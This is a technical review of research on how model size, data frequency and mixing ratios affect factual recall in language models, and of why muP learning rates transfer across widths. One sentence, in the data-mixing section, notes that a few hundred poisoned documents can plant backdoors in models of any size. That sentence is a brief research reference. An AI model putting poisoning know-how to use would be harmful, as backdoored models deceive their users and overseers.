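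For a model with a tenth of the parameters to get the same score, the frequency term has to rise by 1.48, which takes about 1,650 times as many works on the topic (10^(1.48/0.46)). This estimate is rough, since moving each coefficient by one standard error in opposite directions gives a range of about 600 to 5,500. Smith and colleagues warn that the true uncertainty is larger because results from the same model or related topics aren't independent. When they scored only whether a model gave the exact title of a real paper, the coefficients were 2.08 for size and 0.52 for frequency, which raises the factor to 10,000. Doubling the number of parameters roughly makes up for a tenfold drop in topic frequency.

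### Signal and noise

Smith and colleagues explain the formula in terms of superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. The vectors for different concepts must then overlap, and retrieving one concept also picks up traces of others. Two random vectors of length one in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so this interference weakens as N grows. Frequency strengthens the signal of the concept itself. The network recalls a concept if

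f^b > 1/√N,

where f is how often the concept appears in training and b describes how quickly its signal grows with frequency.

If N grows with parameter count as P^g, the minimum frequency for recall is proportional to P^(−g/(2b)). With g and b both equal to 1, a model with a tenth of the parameters would need √10, or about 3.2, times as many mentions of a concept. This is far below the factor of 1,650 because the fitted formula counts works on a *topic*, and most new works add facts to it instead of repeating old ones. Smith and colleagues therefore assume that f grows only as S^d, where d is less than 1.

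On this account, the ratio of the two fitted coefficients, about 3.2, equals g/(2bd). If g and b are 1, d must be about 0.16, so a literature 1,650 times as large would mention a typical paper only about three times as often. But Smith and colleagues also consider g = 0.4, based on how width grows with parameter count, and many other combinations of g, b and d would fit equally well. The data therefore can't separate the effects of network capacity, signal strength and repetition within a literature.

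The account also rests on simplifications. The 1/√N estimate covers a typical pair of concepts and ignores how many others compete with them. Smith and colleagues chose the S-shaped curve because it keeps scores between 0 and 1, not because they derived it from superposition. The curve makes recall improve gradually, but recall might change abruptly when facts compete with web text for a network's capacity. The assumed relation between N and P probably fails altogether at very small sizes. Eight of the nine political science references from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, were the same book with different publication years. The errors of a model this small may reveal little about those of a larger one.

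The number of works on a topic also affects how many a model can choose from. A model asked for ten references on energy can pick famous works from millions, while ten references on preventing rural school dropout would be almost a third of the works on that topic in the catalogue. Low scores on narrow topics may therefore reflect a lack of choice as well as a lack of repetition.

Parameter count also does not capture every difference between models. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B both have 8 billion parameters, but their average scores were 0.32 and 0.05. Under the formula, a gap that large corresponds to about a 27-fold difference in size. Smith and colleagues suggest that training methods and data selection cause such differences. They acknowledge that showing that frequency plays a causal role would require pretraining experiments that vary frequency independently of model size.

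These problems matter most when someone applies the formula to models larger than those used to fit it. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.9 on rural school dropout, while the published, rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are at least 80 times the parameter count of the largest model used in the fit.

### How many mentions a single fact needs

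Studies of individual facts or papers suggest that model size has a much smaller effect on how often each must appear in training text to be recalled. Smith and colleagues found that the median citation count of correctly recalled references fell from 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B to 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base model. Across ten models, it fell by a factor of about 2.2 for each tenfold increase in size. Citation counts are only a rough guide to how often a paper appears in training text, but unlike the topic counts, they describe individual papers.

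In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often pairs such as France and Paris appeared in the same training sequence. They wanted to know when a model represents a relation linearly, meaning that one matrix and one offset can turn the internal vector for any country into the vector that leads to its capital. They tested this by editing one subject's vector to make the model give another subject's answer, and treated a relation as almost perfectly linear if such edits worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

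| Model | Approximate parameters | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

OLMo-1B needed about four times as many co-occurrences as OLMo-7B to represent a relation linearly. In the models whose training Merullo and colleagues could follow, relations that passed the threshold were very likely to be linear even early in training, which suggests that the accumulated count matters more than the stage of training. However, GPT-J needed twice as many co-occurrences as OLMo-7B despite being nearly as large, so the training data or other design choices also seem to matter. Merullo and colleagues say that size may affect the threshold but that three models are too few to draw a conclusion.

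These thresholds are for linear representations, and a model can recall facts without such representations. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars, although each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average and the linear edits worked only 44 per cent of the time.

Even at a single model size, the frequency needed for recall varies with language. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The probability of correct recall correlated with the logarithm of frequency at r = 0.93. The frequency that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't was 12 documents in Spanish, 108 in English and 3,485 in Arabic. These cut-offs classified between 60 and 84 per cent of facts correctly. Many of the facts that the model recalled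 in other languages, despite being rare in them, were common in English, and Liu and colleagues attribute most of these cases to transfer from English. A count in one language can therefore miss much of the relevant training data.

*LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone did not determine which facts models learned and forgot during pretraining, and suggests that when a fact is introduced may also matter. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) studied models that received further pretraining on updated facts. How often a person or place had appeared in the original training data was the strongest predictor of whether the model learned the update. Models briefly learned updates about people and places that had appeared often, then forgot them, and barely learned updates about those that had appeared rarely. The same number of new mentions can therefore have different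 effects on two models with different training histories.

### Co-occurrence and the shape of representations

Word frequencies can also determine how a model arranges concepts internally, and this arrangement may depend less on model size than recall does. In several language models, the vectors for the months form a circle, and those for historical years form a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) derives both shapes from how often words appear near each other.

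They start from a table M whose entry for words i and j is approximately

M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)),

where P_ij is the probability that the words occur near each other, and P_i and P_j are their individual probabilities. The entry is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict. For months, it depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The circle then follows in three steps.

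1. Because only the distance between months matters, each row of the 12-by-12 table for the months is the previous row shifted by one place.
2. The main patterns in such a table, its eigenvectors, are waves around the year. The strongest are a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle in 12 months.
3. A simple word-embedding model, which gives each word a single fixed vector, learns the strongest patterns in M. The heights of the two waves become the months' main coordinates, and plotting a sine against a cosine gives a circle.

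Faster waves add smaller ripples. The same reasoning gives an open curve for years, because they don't wrap around, and a distorted map for places.

Parameter count does not appear in this derivation, but the exact theorem requires vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce all of M. In practice, the circle still appears with far fewer dimensions. Karkada and colleagues removed all direct co-occurrences between months from the statistics of a 25,000-word vocabulary, and vectors with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season and carry enough information to restore the order.

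The predicted shapes matched those in the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2 2B, a 308-million-parameter text-embedding model, and word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. The agreement is more convincing because these models have very different designs, but all of them are small by current standards. The proof covers only word embeddings, and a language model can change its representations in response to context. For example, the other meaning of "May" distorts the month's vector in the word embeddings, but Gemma 2 2B corrects this when the prompt makes clear that the word refers to a month.

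The theory predicts the shape of a representation, but not how accurately a model can use it. Karkada and colleagues show that the squared error of a linear formula that estimates dates from the r strongest waves falls roughly as 1/r. For places, which vary in two dimensions, the error falls more slowly, as 1/√r. A few dimensions are enough for a recognizable curve or map, but precise dates and locations need many more. A small model and a large one could therefore arrange historical years along the same curve and still represent the date of an event with different precision.

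## Learning facts from a small share of the training mix

Experiments with invented biographies can control how often a fact appears and what else a model has to learn alongside it, which studies of natural text can't fully do. When models train only on biographies, the amount they store grows smoothly with parameter count. But when biographies make up a small share of a mix with web text, a small model may store almost none of them, even after thousands of exposures to each. The outcome therefore depends on the model's capacity as well as the number of exposures.

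### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can store. They invented people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Because the values were random, the information in them is easy to calculate. A university picked from a list of 300 carries log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits, and the five values for one person carry about 47 bits.

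They trained models of many sizes on text that contained only these biographies. Whatever their width and depth, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. For the maximum, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites about 3.6 bits, while *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) gives either 0.72 or about 2.2, depending on how one treats the parameters that turn tokens into vectors. But as long as capacity is proportional to parameter count, a small-model result is easy to scale up. If a 100-million-parameter model can store about 4 million biographies, one ten times as large should store about 40 million.

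Other text in the mix can reduce how many useful facts a model learns. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of "junk" for every useful token, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when it saw each fact 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 when it saw each fact 1,000 times.

### Thresholds in model size and mixing ratio

Gu, Lyu and colleagues found a case in which extra exposure did not help (*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, 2025). They trained Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on web text mixed with similar biographies. The mixing ratio, r, is the share of tokens that come from the biographies. To test recall, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as one about someone's birthplace, and checked whether it completed the sentence with exactly the right answer.

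They first held r fixed and trained models of 14 to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, using a set of 320,000 biographies. Recall stayed near zero until the models reached a critical size, then rose quickly to more than 60 per cent. The critical size was smaller when r was larger.

Raising r at a fixed model size had a similar effect. The table shows the 70-million-parameter model's average recall over three runs and roughly how many times each biography appeared.

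| Mixing ratio | Exposures per biography | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 200 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 250 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 300 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 350 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 400 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 450 | 58.1% |

These results could also be explained by a threshold of about 300 exposures before the model starts to learn, so Gu and colleagues kept r at 0.2 and trained the model for 16 times as long. Each biography then appeared about 3,000 times, but recall was still near zero. At r = 0.4, 400 exposures had been enough for 40 per cent recall. The biographies therefore had to make up a large enough share of the text, whereas a few hundred poisoned documents could plant simple backdoors in models of every size tested.

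The small model had enough capacity to store the biographies. If the lists of possible values were about as long as Allen-Zhu and Li's, 320,000 biographies contain roughly 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a 70-million-parameter model can store 140 million bits. The model also learned most of the same biographies when they made up 45 per cent of the mix.

Gu and colleagues also found similar thresholds when the rare material taught a model to calculate the slope of a line or find the largest of 30 numbers, rather than to memorize facts. Their evidence from the largest models is weaker because they trained the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, respectively, which is less than one token per parameter. Recall again rose sharply with r, but models this far from fully trained are a poor test of a theory about how fully trained models use their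 capacity.

### Why training can leave a dataset unlearned

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by comparing training to a knapsack problem, where the goal is to fill a bag of limited size with the items worth the most for the space they take up. The bag is the model's capacity, and an item's value is how much it reduces the test loss, the loss on new text from the same mix.

Suppose a model can store M bits and uses m of them for biographies, leaving M − m for web text. The biographies contain H bits in total, so m can't exceed H. Apart from constants, the loss on the mix is

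L = r × p(H − m) + (1 − r) × A(M − m)^−α.

p is how often each fact appears within the biography data. Each stored bit about a fact reduces the loss by one bit every time the fact appears, so the loss on biographies falls linearly as m grows. The loss on web text follows a power law with constants A and α, so each additional bit of capacity reduces it by less than the one before.

The best use of the next bit depends on two marginal values:

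- one more bit for biographies lowers the total loss by rp;
- one more bit for web text lowers it by (1 − r) × Aα(M − m)^(−α−1).

A small model has learned only the most common patterns in web text, and the next pattern is still worth more than a biography. If web text is worth more even when it already has all of the capacity, the lowest loss comes from storing no biographies at all. Setting the two values equal at m = 0 gives the critical mixing ratio:

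r/(1 − r) = Aα/(p × M^(α+1)).

When r is small, the critical ratio is therefore proportional to 1/(p × M^(α+1)). It falls faster than model size rises.

Suppose the biographies contain 15 million bits and make up a fifth of the mix, and each stored bit lowers the loss on them by 4 units. Suppose also that a model with a capacity of 100 million bits uses all of it for web text, and that the last bit lowers the loss on web text by 1 unit. Weighted by their shares of the mix, both reductions are 0.8 (0.2 × 4 and 0.8 × 1), so this model is exactly at the threshold. With α = 0.283, the value that Gu and colleagues fitted to their web text, the last bit in a model half as large lowers the loss on web text by 2.4 units, or 1.9 after weighting. The weighted reduction from a bit of biographies is still 0.8, so the smaller model achieves a lower total loss by using all its capacity for web text.

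| Capacity (million bits) | Parameters at 2 bits each | Bits for web text (millions) | Bits for biographies (millions) | Biographies stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 million | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 50 million | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 110 | 55 million | 100 | 10 | 67% |
| 115 | 57.5 million | 100 | 15 | 100% |
| 200 | 100 million | 185 | 15 | 100% |

A 15 per cent increase in size takes the model from storing none of the biographies to storing all of them. The critical ratio is 0.38 for the smallest model in the table, 0.20 for the model at the threshold and 0.09 for the largest.

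The condition doesn't include the number of exposures. Longer training adds biographies and web text in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is the better use of capacity. The simple account, in which each exposure strengthens a fact until the model retains it, misses a dependence on model size. Whether a model retains a fact depends on what else could use the same capacity, and in a larger model the remaining uses are less valuable.

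The theory describes the best possible model of a given capacity, not how training finds it. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied the training process and reached a compatible explanation. They proved that, in a simplified network trained on many tasks, the best solution of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task. The network therefore keeps a rare task's feature only if it has higher utility than the least useful feature already kept for common tasks. Otherwise, the network learns a little from each rare example, and training on the common tasks then overwrites it.

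The researchers saw signs of the same process in language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text with an artificial task mixed in. Only the larger models learned the task when it was rare. When the researchers kept the task's overall frequency constant but inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in every batch, the models learned it less well, as one would expect if they forgot between insertions. In the 20-million-parameter model, the updates from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction needed for the task. In the one-billion-parameter model, the average overlap was close to zero. Forgetting may therefore be how a small model reaches the allocation that the knapsack argument predicts.

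### Testing the power law

The same derivation gives a minimum frequency for learning a single fact, which should fall as 1/M^(α+1). To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups of differing frequency and found the frequency below which recall dropped under 80 per cent in models of several sizes. This threshold fell with an exponent of 1.152, against a predicted 1.283. A model ten times as large could therefore learn facts about 14 times as rare, rather than the predicted 19 times. This is reasonably close, especially since the prediction came from a separate measurement of loss on web text.

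Gu and colleagues also tested real facts, though less directly. They used PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about facts from Wikidata, and took monthly views of the matching Wikipedia pages as a rough measure of how often each fact appears online. For each model, they found the popularity above which it answered 60 per cent of questions correctly. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, this threshold generally fell along a straight line when plotted against model size, with both on logarithmic scales. The slope differed between families, though, and two of the three have only three sizes each, so the result supports a power law but not a particular exponent.

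Facts in natural datasets also differ in frequency and difficulty, and each has its own threshold. Average recall across many facts can still rise smoothly with frequency and model size, as it did in the studies of natural text.

### Fewer facts or shorter ones

According to the theory, a developer can get a model to learn more from a rare dataset, without raising its share of the mix, by making each fact in it appear more often. One way is to discard some of the facts. In the example above, a model with a capacity of 50 million bits would learn none of the biographies at r = 0.3, because biographies are worth 1.2 and web text is worth 1.7. If the developer removes half the biographies and repeats the rest twice as often, their value rises to 2.4 and the model stores all the remaining ones.

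Gu and colleagues confirmed this with a 410-million-parameter model and 1.28 million biographies. When they trained on all the biographies, recall was near zero even at r = 0.3, a ratio that already harmed general performance more than they considered acceptable. When they kept a random 25, 50 or 56 per cent of the biographies, the model recalled 23.5, 37.5 and 39.8 per cent of the full set. When they kept 62.5 per cent, recall fell back to almost zero, so a developer who keeps slightly too many facts can end up with a model that recalls almost none of them.

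The other remedy is to state the facts more compactly, so that more fit into the same number of tokens. Gu and colleagues tried this while continuing to train a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on real Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people at r = 0.1. They added short entries that gave only a person's name, birth date and occupation. When these entries amounted to 30 per cent of the original dataset's tokens, each fact appeared about three times as often, and the model learned 20 times as many facts. Removing half the biographies instead gave a fourfold improvement.

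In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) extended the first remedy. They found that a model trained on more information than it can hold stores less than its capacity allows, and that the problem is worse when some facts are much more common than others. They proposed using the training loss to decide which facts to remove.

Allen-Zhu and Li's remedy for junk text is harder to explain as capacity allocation. They put a special marker at the start of every useful passage, much as a website's name might identify its pages, and this reduced the loss of capacity from 20-fold to twofold. The marker doesn't make the facts more frequent or shorter. It seems more likely that it helps the model learn to separate useful text from junk, an ability that a theory of the best possible model already assumes.

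### What a small proxy model can miss

Developers often choose training data by testing candidate datasets on a small proxy model. If the proxy is below the critical size, a dataset can appear useless even though a larger model would learn most of it. Testing several small sizes doesn't help if all of them are below the critical size, because every result is zero and extrapolating from them predicts zero for larger models too.

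Even a fairly large proxy can be too small. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) followed models as they learned to compare two entities. Models with 1 and 7 billion parameters relied on shortcuts throughout training. A 13-billion-parameter model switched to a correct method after about 1 trillion tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so after about 400 billion. The paper's explanation is that natural text contains few examples of the task, and the smaller models lack the capacity to learn it from them. This fits the theory, but no experiment varied how often the task appeared in the training data of these large models.

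Most comparisons of datasets are less likely to mislead. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and measured their loss on six test sets. The losses of a 57-million-parameter proxy generally correlated strongly with those of the largest model, which used 175 times as much compute. On some tests this held even when the proxy's answers were no better than random guesses, because its loss still reflected improvements too small to change its answers.

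This is compatible with the threshold result because Khaddaj and colleagues compared whole training sets, whereas Gu and colleagues looked at one uniform type of fact that made up a minority of the mix. Average loss on broad text mostly reflects common patterns, which models of every size learn. Gu and colleagues also found the threshold in the loss on biographies, so using a more sensitive measure doesn't remove it.

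The correlations for the 40-million-parameter proxy were weaker on two question-answering tests, TriviaQA and SQuAD. The proxy's limited capacity could explain the TriviaQA result, because those questions test factual knowledge. That explanation fits SQuAD less well, because SQuAD supplies a passage containing the answer.

Many individual choices can also be wrong despite a high correlation. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets. Results at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better at 1 billion about 80 per cent of the time, which leaves about 60 wrong predictions among the 300 possible pairs. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better for the same compute. Measuring the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, instead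 of counting correct answers, improved predictions from small models on several benchmarks.

### Why dataset rankings flip

Some of these errors come from the learning rate rather than from model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight increase in the learning rate of a 125-million-parameter model could reverse the ranking of two versions of the same dataset. After one update with learning rate η, the validation loss changes by about

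−η(g_v · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg,

where g is the gradient on the training data, g_v the gradient on the validation data, and H the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures how well the two kinds of data agree. The second depends on curvature and can reverse the ranking when η is large.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They compared 23 datasets, tuning the larger model separately for each. The correlation between the proxy's ranking of the datasets and the larger model's was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at much lower ones. But they tested only training runs that used each document once. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, models needed hundreds of exposures to memorize a biography and learned more slowly at lower learning rates, so a proxy of any size trained this way would probably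 memorize very few. The method is better suited to comparing general text than to testing whether a model will learn a rare set of facts.

Repetition is another cause. A short test run passes over a small, high-quality dataset fewer times than the full run will, which makes giving that dataset a large share of the mix look better than it is. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by shrinking the dataset in proportion to the length of the test. With a 1.17-billion-parameter model and a test one sixteenth as long as the full run, this reduced the error in the predicted best share of web text from 0.85 to 0.10. At 30 million parameters, however, the correction made the prediction worse.

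Zhou and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia and medical text, not recall of individual facts. For factual recall, their correction could introduce a different error. A dataset with a sixteenth of the facts repeats each fact 16 times as often per token, so the critical ratio under Gu and colleagues' formula is about a sixteenth as large. The short test could therefore succeed at a mixing ratio at which the model would not learn the full dataset.

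The best number of repetitions also depends on model size. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found that 16 passes over a mathematical and scientific dataset worked better than eight at 50 million parameters, but worse at 80 million. At 520 million parameters, eight passes did clearly better in all 12 pairs of runs. They held the dataset's share of the mix constant, so runs with fewer passes were also shorter and included less web text.

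Their remedy is to use the trend across several small sizes to choose three candidates, then test all three on the larger model. On two other datasets, these shortlists included the best of the seven options they originally tested at both 200 and 520 million parameters. They estimate that the method would have used about 66 per cent less compute than testing all seven at the larger size.

Other researchers include model size in the formula for choosing a mix. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, extend the idea of competition for capacity to many kinds of text, which share basic skills but differ in rarer ones. They fit the formula to small models and use it to find good mixes for larger ones. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) also finds that the best mix depends on scale. These methods can correct for a gradual change in a dataset's value, but they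 still need small models that learn something from it.

It is less clear whether larger training budgets favour lighter filtering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that filters that help at small scale eventually do worse than no filter when compute is plentiful and data are scarce. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend in the best filtering threshold as compute increased, once noise was taken into account.

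Gu and colleagues' power law offers another way to design the proxy experiment for a rare set of facts, though none of these studies tested it. A model with a tenth of the parameters has a critical ratio 14 to 19 times as high, so an experimenter could keep the mixing ratio fixed and divide the number of facts by the same factor. The small model would then be about as far from its threshold as the large one. The experimenter would still need to measure the exponent for the web text in question, using models large enough to learn at least some of the facts.

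## Learning rates that carry over from narrow to wide networks

Developers usually lower the learning rate as their models grow, which has already complicated the comparisons of poisoned documents and of candidate datasets. A rule that gave the right learning rate at every size would remove this complication. It would also save money, since developers could tune the learning rate on small models.

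The best-known rule of this kind is the Maximal Update Parameterization, or muP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu proposed in 2021. The experimenter finds the best learning rate for a narrow network, then divides it by the ratio of the full network's width to the narrow one's. Romanyukov and colleagues describe an early test in which settings found on a model with about 40 million parameters worked for one with 6.7 billion, and the search added only about 7 per cent to the compute. The rule often works well, but the usual explanation for it seems to hold only at the start of training.

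### Why the best learning rate depends on width

Each output of a layer is a sum with one term per input, so a wider network adds up more terms. If an update moves every weight by 0.001 in whichever direction raises a particular output, and every input has size 1, the output rises by about 0.26 with 256 inputs and about 2.05 with 2,048. A learning rate that suits the narrow network therefore changes the wide network's output eight times as much, which can make training unstable. muP divides the learning rate by eight to keep the effect of each update the same.

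The terms add up this way only if the weight changes line up with the inputs. If the signs of the weight changes and inputs are unrelated, most of the terms cancel, and the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs, from 0.016 to 0.045. Dividing the learning rate by 2.8 would then be enough, so the right divisor depends on how well the weight changes and inputs align.

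Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, put this argument in a form that they could test. A layer multiplies its inputs X by its weights W to give outputs Y = WX, and an update ΔW changes those outputs by ΔY = ΔW X. Write ‖·‖ for the overall size of a table of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. Two quantities then measure alignment on a scale from 0 to 1:

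- weight alignment, α_W = ‖WX‖ / (‖W‖ ‖X‖);
- update alignment, α_ΔW = ‖ΔW X‖ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖X‖).

It follows that

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = (α_ΔW/α_W) × ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖.

The left-hand side is the relative change in the layer's output, which should be the same at every width. For a layer with C inputs, the rule for Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, follows in four steps.

1. Before training, the weights are random and unrelated to the inputs, so α_W is about 1/√C.
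2. The gradient from a single example is a multiple of that example's input. The update therefore lines up with the input, and α_ΔW doesn't depend on C.
3. The alignment ratio, α_ΔW/α_W, therefore grows as √C. In a network m times as wide it is √m times as large, so the relative weight update, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, has to shrink by √m.
4. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η, so ‖ΔW‖ grows as η√C, while the usual initialization keeps ‖W‖ per output the same at any width. With η unchanged, the relative update would *grow* by √m. Making it shrink by √m instead means dividing η by √m twice, or by m.

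### Two kinds of weight decay

Most language models are trained with AdamW, which combines Adam with weight decay. At every step, weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the decay setting. When muP divides η by m, the experimenter can either leave λ alone (standard weight decay) or multiply it by m to keep ηλ the same (independent weight decay).

This choice determines how large the updates are later in training. Gradient updates make the weights grow and decay makes them shrink, until the two effects balance. If each update is at right angles to the current weights, the typical size ρ of a weight settles where

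ρ² = (1 − ηλ)²ρ² + η².

This gives ρ² ≈ η/(2λ), so the relative update, η/ρ, is about √(2ηλ). It depends only on the product ηλ and no longer on the starting weights.

The table applies this to a network eight times as wide as the one used for tuning, with illustrative settings.

| | Narrow network | Wide, standard decay | Wide, independent decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
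| Weight decay λ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Product ηλ | 0.0008 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |
| First relative update, compared with the narrow network | 1 | 1/2.8 | 1/2.8 |
| Relative update once the weights settle | 4% | 1.4% | 4% |

According to the derivation, the wide network's relative updates should be smaller than the narrow network's by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, throughout training. Standard decay keeps them that small, whereas with independent decay they start that small but then grow to the same relative size as in the narrow network. A user who trusted the derivation would therefore choose standard decay.

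In practice, independent decay works better. Several teams had already found that learning rates transferred well only with independent decay, and Kosson and colleagues confirmed this on LLaMA-style language models of up to a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens. With standard decay, the narrow network's best learning rate did not transfer well to the wide network.

### Where the alignment assumptions fail

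To find out why, Kosson and colleagues measured alignment during training in a layer with 128 inputs and in the same layer of a network 16 times as wide. At the start, the alignment ratio was larger in the wide network, as muP assumes. The ratio then quickly fell to about 1 in both networks. Once the ratios are equal, the outputs change at the same rate only if the relative weight updates are also equal, and independent decay makes them equal. Under standard decay, the wide network's outputs changed much more slowly later in training. The detailed plots show one representative layer, but the researchers found the same pattern in a ResNet, an image-recognition network.

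The weak point in the derivation is step 2, which considers one example at a time. A real update averages over a batch, so each token's output changes because of its own gradient and because of interference from all the other tokens. The interference from any one token is weaker by a factor of about √C, but B tokens with random signs together make it stronger by about √B. If the batch is much larger than the width, interference dominates. In a simplified model of a single neuron, Kosson and colleagues get

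α_ΔW ≈ √(1/C + 1/B + φ/(1 + φ)),

where φ is the signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how far the gradients from different tokens agree.

The batches held 1,048,576 tokens, so 1/B is negligible. Early in training the gradients agree strongly. When φ = 1, say, the update alignment is about 0.71 for both 128 and 2,048 inputs, and muP's assumption holds. As φ approaches zero, the alignment falls to 0.088 for 128 inputs and 0.022 for 2,048. It then shrinks as 1/√C, as the weight alignment did at the start, so the ratio between the two alignments no longer depends on width. Later in training the weights consist mostly of recent updates, so they also tend to align with the inputs about as well as the current update does.

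Batch size relative to width is therefore a hidden scale dependence in muP. In the original theory, width goes to infinity while the batch stays fixed, but developers train networks a few thousand units wide on batches of a million tokens or more. The ratio of batch size to width is unlikely to fall as models grow. With 20 training tokens per parameter and the Step Law's batch sizes, a 70-million-parameter model of width 512 would have about 190 tokens in the batch per unit of width, and a 7-billion-parameter model of width 4,096 would have about 330.

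### muP as a form of warmup

Developers usually begin training with a warmup, a period in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. Kosson and colleagues argue that muP with independent decay mainly acts as an extra warmup. To see the effect, compare two settings in the same network, one with η and λ and the other with η/m and mλ. If the weights start at the size at which the first setting would settle, the second setting's relative updates after t steps are smaller by the factor

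1/√(1 + (m² − 1)(1 − ηλ)^(2t)).

For m = 8 and ηλ = 0.0008, this factor is 1/8 at the start, 0.53 after 2,000 updates and 0.81 after 3,000. Real networks make the transition faster than this formula predicts. Kosson and colleagues attribute the difference to momentum, Adam's averaging of recent gradients.

If this account is right, an explicit warmup should be able to replace muP's division of the learning rate. A linear warmup failed to do so, even when it lasted half the run, but an additional exponential warmup that started at 1/m of the usual learning rate gave good transfer without muP's scaling. The exponential warmup sometimes needed tuning and was slightly less stable at high learning rates. This is fairly strong evidence that the division matters mostly early in training, although the added warmup slowed every parameter, while muP slows only the large weight matrices. ResNets didn't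 need the extra warmup.

The same analysis explains why learning rates transfer moderately well without weight decay, even though the alignment ratio still falls to about 1. The weights keep growing, so after t updates ρ² is about ρ₀² + tη², where ρ₀ is their starting size. Once the second term dominates, the relative update is about 1/√t regardless of the learning rate. The wide network's lower learning rate then no longer makes its relative updates smaller, which offsets the failure of the alignment assumption. An experimenter who tested muP without weight decay would see it work and could easily take that as support for the usual derivation.

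### Defences of the theory and other explanations

Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, reached the opposite conclusion about alignment. In transformers trained with AdamW, alignment fell during training but depended little on width, even after about 2,000 batches. They measured the total change in the weights since the start of training, whereas Kosson and colleagues measured the latest update. Both results could be correct, because noise that dominates one update may average out over thousands. The total change arguably matters more for what a network finally learns, so this result is a serious defence of the theory. But 2,000 batches is only about a tenth as long as Kosson and colleagues' main runs.

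Haas and colleagues tried to explain why ordinary training, with one learning rate for all layers, tolerates higher rates than the theory allows. According to the theory, any rate that falls more slowly than 1/width will make the outputs diverge, yet the best rate often falls only as 1/√width. They proved that with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, the outputs can grow without destabilizing the rest of the network. Their explanation keeps the alignment assumption and attributes the theory's error to its treatment of the loss.

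*Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) measured an alignment between the two extremes and found good transfer when the learning rate fell as width^(−3/4). For a network eight times as wide, exponents of 1/2, 3/4 and 1 mean dividing the learning rate by 2.8, 4.8 or 8. An experimenter who compared only nearby widths could easily confuse the three exponents, but they are easier to distinguish at 64 times the width, where the divisors are 8, 23 and 64.

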